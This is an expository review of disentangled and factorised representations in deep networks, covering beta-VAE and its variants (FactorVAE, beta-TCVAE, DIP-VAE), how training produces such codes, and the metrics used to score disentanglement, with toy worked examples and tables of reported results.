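# Disentangled and Factorised Representations in Deep Networks: How They Emerge and Whether They Help Generalisation

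## What a disentangled code is and why recombination was expected from it

A deep neural network turns each input into a series of lists of numbers, and any one of those lists is a representation, or code, of the input. A disentangled representation stores each independent property of the input, such as an object's position, size or colour, in a separate part of the code. Researchers have wanted such codes largely because they expected them to help a network handle familiar properties in unfamiliar combinations. They therefore study both what makes training produce these codes and whether the codes bring the expected benefit. A decade of experiments has not settled the second question. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation an open topic of debate, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial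 Generalization* (2026) still describes it as unclear.

### A blob and its codes

A black image of 64 by 64 pixels with one soft white blob on it contains 4,096 numbers, but such images differ only in the horizontal position x and the vertical position y of the blob's centre. These are the generative factors, the independent properties that vary across the data. An encoder is a network that maps the image to a short code, and each number in the code is a latent dimension (many papers write "latent unit"). A decoder is a network that maps the code back to an image. If the two networks are trained together to reproduce their input, the code has to carry the information the decoder needs to rebuild the image.

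In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on blobs of this kind. A VAE is an encoder and decoder that reconstruct data through a noisy code kept close to a simple prior distribution. The VAE spread the two position coordinates over four latent dimensions, while a variant with a much tighter limit on the code's information used two.

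The simplest code for the blob's position is (x, y). The code (x+y, x−y) contains the same information. For example, a blob at x = 3, y = 1 has the code (4, 2), and half the sum of these two numbers gives x, while half their difference gives y. Apart from scale and the order of the entries, this is the first code with its axes rotated by 45 degrees. But if the blob moves one step to the right, both numbers rise by one, and neither number alone determines the horizontal position.

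The code (x, y) is disentangled because each latent dimension varies with one generative factor and not the other. The rotated code holds the same information but is entangled, because each dimension mixes both factors. The entanglement is mild, since a linear readout (a linear classifier or regressor trained on the code while the network stays fixed) can recover x perfectly with weights of one half and one half. A code that assigned arbitrary serial numbers to the 4,096 possible positions would also lose no information, but a linear readout would fail to recover x from it. The term "entangled" covers both of these codes and everything between them.

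Disentangling also differs from invariance. A code that drops y is invariant to vertical position, which suits a task that needs only x. But in *Representation Learning*, a review that shaped the field's aims, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued that we usually can't tell in advance which properties later tasks will need, so the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little as is practical.

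### Single units or orthogonal subspaces

Each code is a point in a plane whose axes are the latent dimensions. Under the rotated code, moving the blob right shifts the point in the direction (1, 1), and moving it up shifts the point in the direction (1, −1). The dot product of these directions is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are at right angles. Each factor still has its own direction, but that direction does not lie along an axis.

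A code is factored if each factor has its own subspace (a line, a plane or something larger) orthogonal to those of the other factors. These subspaces need not line up with single units. The rotated blob code is factored but not disentangled. The skewed code (x, x+y) is neither, because its directions for x and y, (1, 1) and (0, 1), meet at 45 degrees.

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured this geometry. They varied one property of a scene, such as the camera's viewpoint, and calculated the fraction of the resulting variance in activity that fell outside the subspace containing most of the variance from the other properties. A population in which every neuron responds to several properties can still score highly on this measure. They also showed in a simulation why the right angle matters. With noisy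 data and few training examples, a linear classifier did worse when the directions of two variables were less than a right angle apart, even though the variables remained linearly separable.

One structured alternative to a factored code is a joint code, which represents whole combinations of factors. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) worked out how many dimensions each code needs in networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence. If the hidden state of factor n has d_n dimensions, a factored code needs the sum of the (d_n − 1), while a joint code needs the product of all the d_n, minus one. For five factors of three dimensions each, that is 10 against 242. However, the factored code preserves every prediction only if the factors are independent of one another once the observed symbols are known. Otherwise it loses the correlations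 between them.

This distinction matters for reading the evidence because much of what is known about networks trained for ordinary tasks concerns subspaces, not single units. The literature's terms do not mark the distinction consistently. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) note that the field has not agreed on how "factorised" and "disentangled" differ. Some authors treat the words as synonyms, others reserve "factorised" for the stricter case of one coordinate per factor, and Liang and colleagues use the two interchangeably.

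### A rival definition from symmetry

Both definitions so far require someone to supply a list of generative factors. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed starting from transformations instead. Their example is a small grid world with one object, which can step horizontally, vertically, or around a circle of hues. If the object leaves the grid at one edge, it comes back at the opposite edge. Any move can be undone, and any two moves in succession amount to another move, so the moves form a mathematical group, G. This group splits into three subgroups, G = G_x × G_y × G_c, each of which changes one property and leaves the other two alone.

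Let f be the whole route from a state of the world, w, through the rendered image to the code. The code is disentangled with respect to that split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every move g has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. Moving and then encoding gives the same result as encoding and then moving: f(g·w) = g·f(w).
3. The code space divides into subspaces Z_x, Z_y and Z_c, such that each subgroup changes its own subspace and leaves the rest fixed.

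A stricter, linear version of the symmetry definition also requires each transformation's counterpart in the latent space to be a matrix multiplication. For example, if there are N hues on a circle, hue number c can be written as the pair (cos 2πc/N, sin 2πc/N), and a step to the next hue rotates that pair by a fixed angle. The symmetry definition accepts this code, although hue takes up two latent dimensions. Most of the scores in use at the time would have penalised it because they were designed for one dimension per factor.

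The definition also rules out some codes that seem possible, such as one that disentangles an object's rotations about three axes. A quarter turn about the first axis followed by one about the second leaves the object in a different pose from the same turns in reverse order, so the group of 3D rotations does not split into three independent parts. A code can still separate orientation as a whole from colour.

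The definition is permissive in other respects. It doesn't fix the axes or the angles between subspaces, so the rotated blob code and the skewed code (x, x+y) both satisfy it. Whether a code counts as disentangled also depends on the chosen split. A code that keeps position in one two-dimensional block is disentangled if the split is between position and colour, but entangled if horizontal and vertical moves count separately. Some symmetry groups also allow splits that mix colour with position, and the definition doesn't rule these out. Higgins and colleagues assume that a natural split is given, and suggest that an agent could find it by acting on the world. A follow-up, *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019), argues that this interaction is necessary. The symmetry view therefore replaces the question of what the factors are with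 the question of which split is right, which is more precise but not obviously easier to answer.

### Why recombination seemed to follow

Researchers expected disentangled codes to help with recombination because factors have far fewer individual values than combinations. Five factors with ten values each give 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, but only 50 individual values. A learner that treats every combination as a separate item has 100,000 things to learn, while one that learns each factor separately has only 50, plus the rule for combining them. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) built a dataset from three shapes, 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations, which gives 737,280 images from 113 values.

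Bengio and colleagues had made this argument in a more general form. Methods such as clustering or nearest neighbours need on the order of N parameters to distinguish N regions of the input, whereas N features that can switch on and off independently can distinguish up to 2^N. The gain comes from reusing each parameter for many inputs that are not near neighbours. They assumed that most of what is learnt about one factor holds across many settings of the others. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) even compared disentangling the factors to solving in advance any task that the data might be used for.

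For the blob, the hope can be written out exactly. The brightness of the pixel in column i and row j is

exp(−(i−x)²/2s²) · exp(−(j−y)²/2s²),

where s is the blob's width. The first term depends only on x and the second only on y. A decoder that had learnt both profiles, and multiplied them, could draw a blob in places where it had never seen one. Liang and colleagues generalise the point by counting the smallest number of such products whose sum gives the target function. The fewer it takes, the more compositional the function. Each pixel of the blob image needs just one.

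Training may not find a compositional solution even though one exists. The encoder must place unseen combinations at the right coordinates, although it has processed only seen ones. The decoder must then treat those coordinates separately, although it could fit the training data equally well by memorising which pairs of coordinates go with which pictures. Either step can fail even when the code is perfectly disentangled on every training image. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call these failures encoder error and decoder error in *Lost in Latent Space*.

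Early results still looked encouraging. In the 2016 paper, Higgins and colleagues removed about 45 per cent of the factor combinations from training, including every small square. They then encoded pairs of held-out images that differed in one factor and used a linear classifier to identify that factor from the change in the code. The classifier did well on a disentangled code and significantly worse on an entangled one. This is evidence about the encoder only, because the score doesn't depend on whether the decoder can draw a small square. The comparison was also extreme, because the entangled model was trained with no pressure on its code rather than the usual amount.

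### Three ways to hold data out

Compositional generalisation, which Montero and colleagues call "combinatorial generalisation", is correct behaviour on combinations of factor values that never occurred together in training, although each value occurred separately. In their example, a model that has learnt to generate red triangles and blue squares should also be able to generate blue triangles and red squares. For the blob, one can train on every position outside a central block, so that every row and column appears in training but the positions inside the block do not.

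How much data is left out of training makes a large difference. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) separated three tests that earlier work had tended to treat as one. The last column below applies them to five factors with ten values each.

| Test | What training omits | Example | Omitted from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | One combination of values of all the factors | Large ellipses in the bottom right corner within one range of rotations | 1 |
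| Recombination-to-range | Every image that pairs certain values of some factors, whatever the others are | All squares in the right half | 1,000 for one pair of values |
| Extrapolation | Every image with certain values of one factor | Anything in the right half | 10,000 for one value |

Success at recombination-to-element is weak evidence that a network can recombine factors. In their main version of the test, Montero and colleagues divided each of five factors into three bins and removed one of the 243 resulting combinations. The training set still contains images very similar to each omitted one, so a network with an entangled code can pass by interpolating between them. In recombination-to-range, removing all squares from the right half takes out a sixth of the images, including most of the similar ones, so the network has to combine "square" with "right". *Scalable Evaluation and Neural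 Models for Compositional Generalization* therefore treats recombination-to-range as the rigorous form of the test.

Extrapolation is a different and harder problem than recombination. If no shape ever appeared on the right during training, there is no known value to recombine, and even an ideal compositional code might not help. A failure to extrapolate therefore does not count against the expectation that disentangled codes help with recombination.

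### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back to neuroscience, where Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that a main function of the sensory brain is to reduce redundancy in its input. In 1989 Barlow and colleagues framed this as a search for the binary code that loses no information and has the smallest sum of the entropies of its individual bits. That sum is never less than the entropy of the data, and it equals that entropy only if the bits are statistically independent, in which case the code is called factorial.

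Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way to train neural networks to search for a factorial code. Each unit of the code has a predictor that estimates its value from the other units. Training improves the predictors while pushing each unit towards values that its predictor cannot predict. Schmidhuber expected such codes to speed up later supervised learning, and stressed that the method could remove nonlinear as well as linear redundancy.

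Independent component analysis addresses a narrower problem, in which the observations are weighted sums of independent sources. It needs the sources to be non-Gaussian, as the blob example shows. If x and y are spread evenly over a square, x+y can only be near its maximum when x−y is near zero, and this dependence distinguishes the rotated code from the original. If x and y are instead independent Gaussians with equal spread, x+y and x−y are also independent, and the statistics cannot distinguish the two codes. A factorial code is therefore not always disentangled, because its components can be statistically independent without each corresponding to a factor. Bengio and colleagues recognised that the two aims are related but doubted that a linear transformation could connect real images to their underlying causes.

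Their review made disentangling an explicit goal for deep learning, but left open how to turn that goal into a training criterion and whether anything beyond fitting the data well was necessary. Most early attempts relied on prior knowledge of the factors, and the rest scaled poorly. In 2016 Higgins and colleagues applied Barlow's principle to the variational autoencoder by limiting how much information its code could carry.

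## The beta-VAE and its variants, 2016 to 2018

Higgins and colleagues limited the information in the code with a single number, β, which multiplies one term of the VAE's loss function. The main follow-ups over the next two years tried either to explain why this helped or to increase the weight on only the useful part of that term.

### How a VAE charges for information

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, set out the method that all these papers build on. For each image x, it has four steps:

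1. The encoder outputs two numbers for each latent dimension j, a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j.
2. Random noise turns them into the code: z_j = μ_j + σ_j·ε_j, where ε_j is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. The decoder turns the code z into a prediction for every pixel.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to lower the loss, −E[ln p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

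The first part of the loss, the reconstruction term, is small when the decoder gives the true image a high probability, averaged over the noise. The second part, the KL term, measures how far q(z|x), the distribution of codes for this one image, is from the prior p(z), a standard normal distribution in every dimension. Their sum is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the image under the model, so lowering it also fits a generative model to the data.

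Kingma and Welling let the noise in each dimension be independent of the noise in the others (a diagonal posterior). Other choices were open to them, but this one makes the KL term a simple sum with one entry per latent:

½(μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²).

A latent that ignores the image, with μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1, has a KL penalty of zero. It can carry information only if its mean varies between images or its noise shrinks, and either change increases the penalty.

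If a latent has the same σ for every image and its codes, taken over the whole dataset, match the prior, then the codes have variance 1. The noise contributes σ² of this and the means contribute 1 − σ². Replacing μ_j² in the formula with 1 − σ² gives an average KL penalty of −ln σ, which is 0.69 nats at σ = 0.5 and 2.3 nats at σ = 0.1 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Since 2.3 is ln 10, the penalty at σ = 0.1 equals the information needed to specify one of ten equally likely levels. Using a latent this precise lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the penalty.

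### Multiplying the price by beta

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, started from a constrained problem, which was to reconstruct the data as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a fixed limit. Attaching a multiplier to the constraint gives the beta-VAE loss:

−E[ln p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, the two latents above stay in use only if they reduce the reconstruction loss by at least 2.8 and 9.2 nats, respectively.

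A toy calculation shows how raising β affects different factors. Suppose that knowing a factor exactly would reduce reconstruction loss by R nats, and that noise in its latent loses a share σ² of that reduction. The factor then contributes Rσ² − β ln σ to the loss, which is lowest at σ² = β/(2R). For a factor with R = 50, σ is 0.1 when β = 1 and 0.2 when β = 4, so the code still carries the factor, but less precisely. For a factor with R = 1.5, σ is 0.58 when β = 1. When β = 4 the formula gives a value above 1, so the latent switches off and the code drops the factor.

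Higgins and colleagues expected a larger β to encourage disentangling for two reasons. It limits the information in the code more tightly, which should favour the most efficient description of the data. It also pulls the code more strongly towards the prior, whose dimensions are independent, so the dimensions of the code should become more independent too. They recognised that independence alone is not enough for disentangling.

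β = 1 is an arbitrary dividing line. If the decoder treats pixels as Gaussian, the reconstruction term is the squared error divided by twice an assumed pixel variance, and doubling that variance has the same effect on training as doubling β. The best β also depends on the network, and codes with more latents needed a larger β. This may explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. In 2016 Higgins and colleagues reported that a model with β = 1 and ten latents disentangled chair rotation, but in 2017 a model with β = 1 and 32 latents failed to do so on a larger set of chairs.

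### Results on shapes, chairs and faces

The 2017 paper compared the beta-VAE with the ordinary VAE, InfoGAN and DC-IGN. InfoGAN trains an image generator against a network trained to tell generated images from real ones, and also rewards the generator for making some of its random inputs recoverable from the image. DC-IGN is semi-supervised and requires the number of factors to be specified in advance.

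Higgins and colleagues compared the models by eye on photographs of celebrities, rendered chairs and rendered faces. They encoded an image, moved one latent from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and looked at what changed in the decoded pictures. On the chairs, a beta-VAE with β = 5 had separate latents for viewing angle, width and leg style. The ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style, and InfoGAN used its continuous latent for either angle or width. The beta-VAE also generated an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the data. On the celebrity photographs, a beta-VAE with β = 250 separated viewing angle from emotion, which the VAE mixed. InfoGAN did better in some respects; for example, it learned a latent for sunglasses.

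They ran a numerical test on the 2016 paper's dataset of hearts, ovals and squares, which became known as dSprites. The first score in the table is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor pairs of images share, using only the differences between their codes. The second is the accuracy of a linear readout of each factor's value, averaged over all five factors.

| Code | Naming the shared factor | Reading factor values |
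|---|---|---|
| True factors | 100% | not reported |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% | 40.0% |
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% | 43.0% |
| Principal components | 84.9% | 41.3% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% | 28.6% |
| VAE, β = 1 | 61.6% | 21.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% | 20.4% |
| Independent components | 42.0% | 30.5% |

On the first score, the beta-VAE's 99.2% matched a method that had extra information. But Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude failed runs, so 99.2% describes a good run rather than a typical one. On the second score, the beta-VAE barely beat principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the pixels. It did better on rotation (20% against 6%) but worse on position (51% against about 60%).

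*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) repeated the first test with a different linear classifier. The VAE scored 81.3% and the beta-VAE with β = 4 scored 80.7%. The beta-VAE did better only with a much larger β of 60, scoring 95.7%.

Higgins and colleagues found that a large β made reconstructions blurrier, and that factors that change only a few pixels could disappear from the code, as in the toy calculation. Kumar and colleagues measured the error per pixel on dSprites, which rose from 0.0017 for the VAE to 0.0032 with β = 4 and 0.0113 with β = 60. At β = 60, every generated shape looked like a hazy blob. Disentangling also peaked at an intermediate β, because when the code can't hold all the factors, several of them end up in the same latents.

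### What the data contributed

The beta-VAE receives no labels, so any factors it learns must come from the images and the training method. In 2016, Higgins and colleagues tested the effect of the images by training models with β = 4 on subsets of dSprites in which neighbouring values of a factor differed by more pixels. Disentangling declined as these gaps grew. Having fewer images does not fully explain the decline, because the same model still disentangled a subset with 55 per cent of the images and no such gaps.

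Another experiment used an "amoeba" with four arms, in which two hidden variables each set the lengths of one pair. The model learned one latent for each hidden variable, plus a third that switched between the two halves of one variable's range, but it did not learn a separate latent for each arm. This fits Barlow's principle, because the arms in a pair always change together and separate codes for them would be redundant. It also limits the recombination we can expect, since such a code has no obvious way to represent a pair with one long arm and one short arm if no such pair appeared in training.

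The 2016 paper also tested the codes on new objects. An encoder trained on hearts, ovals and squares processed images of mushrooms, rectangles and triangles, and a fitted linear map converted its codes into inputs for a decoder trained on the new shapes. Pixel reconstruction error, adjusted for object size, was 0.42 with β = 4 and 0.93 with β = 0. The disentangled code preserved size, position and rotation fairly well but sometimes confused the shapes. As in the test on held-out combinations, the comparison model had no KL penalty on its code, so it was not an ordinary VAE.

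### Latents as noisy channels

A limit on information doesn't obviously favour encoding one factor in each latent. In 2018 Burgess and colleagues described the cause of this alignment as unknown and proposed a two-step explanation.

"Understanding disentangling in beta-VAE" (Burgess et al., 2018) treats each latent as a noisy channel. The encoder outputs a mean, noise is added, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the result. The KL term is an upper bound on the information that the latents transmit about the image. The easiest way to lower it is to let the noisy codes of different images overlap, but the decoder then confuses those images. This confusion adds least to the reconstruction error when the images look alike. A large beta, which gives the KL term more weight, therefore favours codes in which neighbouring points represent similar images.

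On their blob dataset with β = 1, four latents encoded the blob's position. In most places a small step in the latent space moved the blob slightly, but at certain boundaries the blob jumped. Near these boundaries the decoder also drew poor images, some with two blobs. With β = 150, two latents encoded the position, and small steps in them always moved the blob slightly.

The rotated code (x+y, x−y) keeps similar images together as well as (x, y) does, so keeping them together doesn't determine the axes. The second step of the explanation is that factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. In dSprites, an error of a few pixels in position hurts reconstruction more than an error in size does, so the best code stores position more precisely than size. Under a diagonal posterior, the network sets the noise independently for each latent, so it can give two factors different precision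 only by putting them in different latents.

The blob's horizontal and vertical positions are equally useful for reconstruction, so this argument gives no reason to prefer (x, y) to the rotated code. Yet the position latents in the 2017 experiments lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes, which Higgins and colleagues described as very common though not guaranteed. Later proofs about diagonal noise give a more general reason for this alignment.

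To test the idea that factors differ in value, Burgess and colleagues built a simplified model of dSprites. They gave it the true factors, each on its own channel, and let it learn only how strongly to scale each factor and how much noise to add. A heavy penalty kept the KL term close to a target C, which they raised from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats the model spent everything on position, split equally between the two coordinates. Size began to receive capacity at about 6 nats, and the other factors followed:

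| KL term | What the reconstructions got right |
|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | Position only |
| 7.3 nats | Position and size |
| 15.4 nats | Position, size and shape |
| 23.8 nats | All of these and rotation |

The experiment supports the claim that some factors are worth encoding under a tighter information constraint than others. It cannot show that a network would separate the factors on its own, because the model received them already separated.

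Burgess and colleagues then applied the same schedule to a full VAE, whose encoder sees only images. They replaced β·KL in the loss with 1000·|KL − C| and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps on dSprites, or to 50 nats for celebrity photographs. This capacity annealing is meant to let the code settle on the most valuable factors first, then add the rest without disturbing them. On a coloured version of dSprites, the model used separate latents for the two coordinates, size, shape and rotation, used three more for colour, and left two unused. Its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye, so a model can disentangle factors without the blur of the beta-VAE. However, Burgess and colleagues showed only example pictures as evidence and gave no disentanglement scores for these models.

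### Three parts of the KL term

Capacity annealing changes how large the KL term may be. Another approach starts from the observation that the term combines several quantities, of which perhaps only one matters for disentangling. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, separated three of them. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, which one samples by picking an image at random and encoding it, and let q(z_j) be the same for latent j alone. The logarithm inside the KL term splits exactly:

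ln [q(z|x) / p(z)] = ln [q(z|x) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / ∏q(z_j)] + ln [∏q(z_j) / p(z)].

Averaged over images and noise, the three pieces on the right are:

- the mutual information between image and code, which is how much the code reveals about the image
- the total correlation, which is zero only if the latents are statistically independent of one another
- the per-dimension KL, which adds up how far each latent's own distribution is from the prior.

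In the blob example, if x and y are independent Gaussians with equal spread, the codes (x, y) and (x+y, x−y) both have a total correlation of zero. The two entries of the skewed code (x, x+y) have a correlation of 0.71, which gives a total correlation of 0.35 nats. A penalty on total correlation would therefore remove the skew but leave the rotation.

The split also clarifies the experiment with the simplified model. The mutual information is at most ln 737,280 = 13.5 nats, because dSprites has 737,280 equally likely images. When the KL term was 23.8 nats, at least 10.3 of them must therefore have come from the other two parts.

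The beta-VAE multiplies all three parts by β. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argued that an extra charge on mutual information is neither necessary nor desirable, because it removes what the decoder needs for a sharp image and, in extreme cases, what anyone would need to recover the factors. They and two other groups proposed methods that leave its weight at 1:

| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-dimension KL |
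|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih) | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| Beta-TCVAE (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | β | 1 |
| DIP-VAE (Kumar and colleagues) | 1 | 1, plus a penalty on correlations | 1, plus a penalty on variances |

### FactorVAE and the beta-TCVAE

FactorVAE and the beta-TCVAE have the same objective, with 1 + γ in FactorVAE equal to β in the beta-TCVAE. They differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) is a mixture of the code distributions of all the training images.

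To estimate the total correlation, Kim and Mnih took a batch of codes and shuffled each latent's values among the images, separately from the other latents. This keeps each latent's own distribution but removes any dependence between latents. They then trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If D(z) is its estimate of the probability that z is real, then the average of ln [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over real codes approximates the total correlation. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, D is one half and the estimate is zero. The estimates were consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training.

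On dSprites, the best setting of FactorVAE reached a mean disentanglement score of about 0.82 over ten runs, against 0.73 for the best beta-VAE, at the same reconstruction error. Both figures use a new score that Kim and Mnih designed after finding that a beta-VAE that failed to encode rotation still got 100 per cent on the earlier one. On a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, the two methods had similar top scores, and FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3515 against 3570). Neither method reliably captured shape in either dataset.

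Kim and Mnih also stressed that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors. If no latent depends on the image, the latents are independent but carry no information about it. Low total correlation is therefore meaningful only if the reconstructions stay good.

Chen and colleagues estimated total correlation without a second network. They approximated q(z) with a weighted sum over the images in the current batch, always including the image that produced the code. Without that image the estimate would be close to zero, because few other images have codes near the same point. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes the estimate as tractable but biased, and Chen and colleagues had acknowledged the bias.

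Chen et al. (2018) scored models by how much more information the most informative latent carries about each factor than the second most informative. The beta-TCVAE had the highest median score of the methods they compared, but the lower half of its runs could still score poorly. On dSprites, the best runs scored 0.53 for the beta-TCVAE and 0.50 for the beta-VAE, so the main gain was a better chance of a good run. The beta-TCVAE also kept its lead when some combinations of a face's two viewing angles were sampled up to four times as often as others, although this bias made good runs rarer for every method.

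Two other results from Chen and colleagues complicate the case for the new objective. Removing the mutual information penalty made no significant difference, so this penalty, which Kim and Mnih considered harmful, seems to do little damage at its normal weight. FactorVAE also did worse than the beta-VAE on dSprites when Chen and colleagues used fully connected networks instead of the convolutional ones Kim and Mnih had used. The same objective can therefore rank above or below the beta-VAE, depending on the architecture and on how the total correlation penalty is estimated.

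### DIP-VAE

Kumar and colleagues tried to reduce the second and third parts together by pulling q(z) towards the prior. They compared covariances rather than estimating either part. The prior has variance 1 in each dimension and no correlation between dimensions, so their DIP-VAE adds to the loss the squared differences between the covariance matrix of the codes and the identity matrix. The covariances of the codes can be estimated from a single batch.

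Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. If z₁ is a standard normal variable and z₂ is its square, the two are uncorrelated even though z₁ completely determines z₂. The basic DIP-VAE penalty applies to correlations, so it wouldn't penalise that dependence.

DIP-VAE has two versions. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, which forces every latent to vary with the input. If there are more latents than factors, as in dSprites, this can split one factor across several latents. DIP-VAE-II applies the penalty to the noisy codes, whose variance can come from the noise alone, so extra latents can carry no information about the input.

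Kumar and colleagues devised a new score for disentanglement. On the celebrity photographs, DIP-VAE-I almost matched the best beta-VAE on this score (3.69 against 3.72), with a much lower reconstruction error (0.090 against 0.157). On dSprites, DIP-VAE-II came close to the beta-VAE with β = 60 (0.53 against 0.55), again with less error. DIP-VAE-I beat the same beta-VAE on the score from 2017 (98.7 against 95.7) but scored far lower on the new one (0.19 against 0.55). When Kumar and colleagues changed the latents one at a time and looked at the images, the beta-VAE appeared better disentangled, which matched the new score.

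## How disentanglement is scored, 2017 to 2026

DIP-VAE-I beat the beta-VAE on one disentanglement score and lost badly on another. Such conflicts are common, because the scores that researchers proposed in 2017 and 2018 do not all measure the same property. All of these scores require known generative factors, so researchers compute them mainly on synthetic datasets such as dSprites. The alternative was to vary one latent at a time and judge the decoded images by eye, which Kim and Mnih considered too slow and subjective for comparing algorithms.

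### Holding one factor fixed

The BetaVAE score, from the 2017 paper by Higgins and colleagues, is the accuracy of a classifier built in four steps:

1. Pick a factor k and draw L pairs of images. The two images in a pair share the value of k, while the other factors vary at random.
2. Encode the images and take the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair, latent by latent.
3. Average these differences over the pairs: (1/L) Σ |z − z′|.
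4. Train a linear classifier to name k from the average.

If one latent encodes only factor k, its average difference is zero whenever k is fixed. The classifier can then learn to identify the fixed factor by which latent has an average difference of zero.

The metric is flawed because the classifier can identify the fixed factor even when no average difference is zero. Suppose there are two factors, x and y, and the code stores only x. The average difference is zero when x is fixed and positive when y is fixed, so the classifier is always right, although the code contains nothing about y. Kim and Mnih pointed out that a code can score 100 per cent with only K − 1 of the K factors disentangled, and their beta-VAE did so while ignoring rotation. They also objected that a linear classifier can combine several latents to detect one factor, and that its accuracy can depend on the optimiser, the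 starting weights and the length of training.

Their FactorVAE score passes on much less information. It uses a batch of images that share the value of factor k, and divides each latent by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. The classifier receives only the index of the latent that varies least within the batch:

j* = argmin_j Var(z_j within the batch) / Var(z_j over the dataset).

A majority vote then assigns each latent to the factor for which it most often had the lowest variance, and the score is the share of batches this assignment classifies correctly. If the code stores only x, its single active latent has the lowest variance every time, so every batch is assigned to the same factor and the score falls to 50 per cent.

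Both scores need images in which a chosen factor stays fixed, so they require a renderer or a fully labelled grid of images. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* used 10,000 training points for the BetaVAE classifier, each averaged over 64 pairs of images. Training the classifier for one model therefore took 1.28 million encodings, which is more than the number of images in dSprites.

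### Comparing every latent with every factor

Four other scores need only a sample of images labelled with their factor values. Each starts from a table with one row per latent and one column per factor, where each entry measures how strongly that latent and factor are related. The scores differ in how they compute the entries and how they summarise the table.

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced with the beta-TCVAE, fills the table with mutual information, the number of bits that a latent reveals about a factor. For each factor v_k it takes the difference between the two most informative latents and divides by the factor's entropy H(v_k):

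MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_first; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k)] / H(v_k).

The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score of Kumar and colleagues takes the same kind of gap from a different table. Its entries are the R² of a linear regression that predicts the factor from one latent alone, or a classifier's score if the factor is a category:

SAP = (1/K) Σ_k [S_first,k − S_second,k].

MIG and SAP both reward a code in which a single latent dominates each factor. Neither checks whether that latent also dominates another factor.

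Modularity runs the comparison the other way, along the rows. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, defined it from the mutual information m_if between latent i and factor f. If θ_i is the largest entry in row i and there are N factors, the modularity of latent i is

1 − Σ m_if² / (θ_i² (N − 1)),

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest entry. It is 1 if the latent is informative about one factor only, and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. The score for the whole code is the average over latents. Since a modular code may still omit some factors, Ridgeway and Mozer added a second score, explicitness, which measures how well logistic regression on the whole code can identify each factor value.

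Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores known together as DCI. They train one regressor (a probe) per factor on the whole code, and record the importance R_ij of latent i for predicting factor j. For K factors and M latents, the scores are:

- **Disentanglement.** Divide row i by its sum to get shares P_ij. The score of latent i is 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij, which is 1 if it matters for one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The average over latents gives more weight to those with more total importance, so unused latents hardly count.
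- **Completeness.** Divide column j by its sum to get shares Q_ij. The score of factor j is 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_M Q_ij, which is 1 if a single latent supplies everything that the probe uses.
- **Informativeness.** This is the probe's prediction error, so lower is better.

### The scores on four small codes

Let x and y be independent factors, each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so each has an entropy of 2 bits. The table gives the scores for four noiseless codes. Chance is 50 per cent in the first two columns.

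| Code | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | MIG | SAP | Modularity | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x+y, x−y) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (x, x, y) | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| (4x+y, 0) | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

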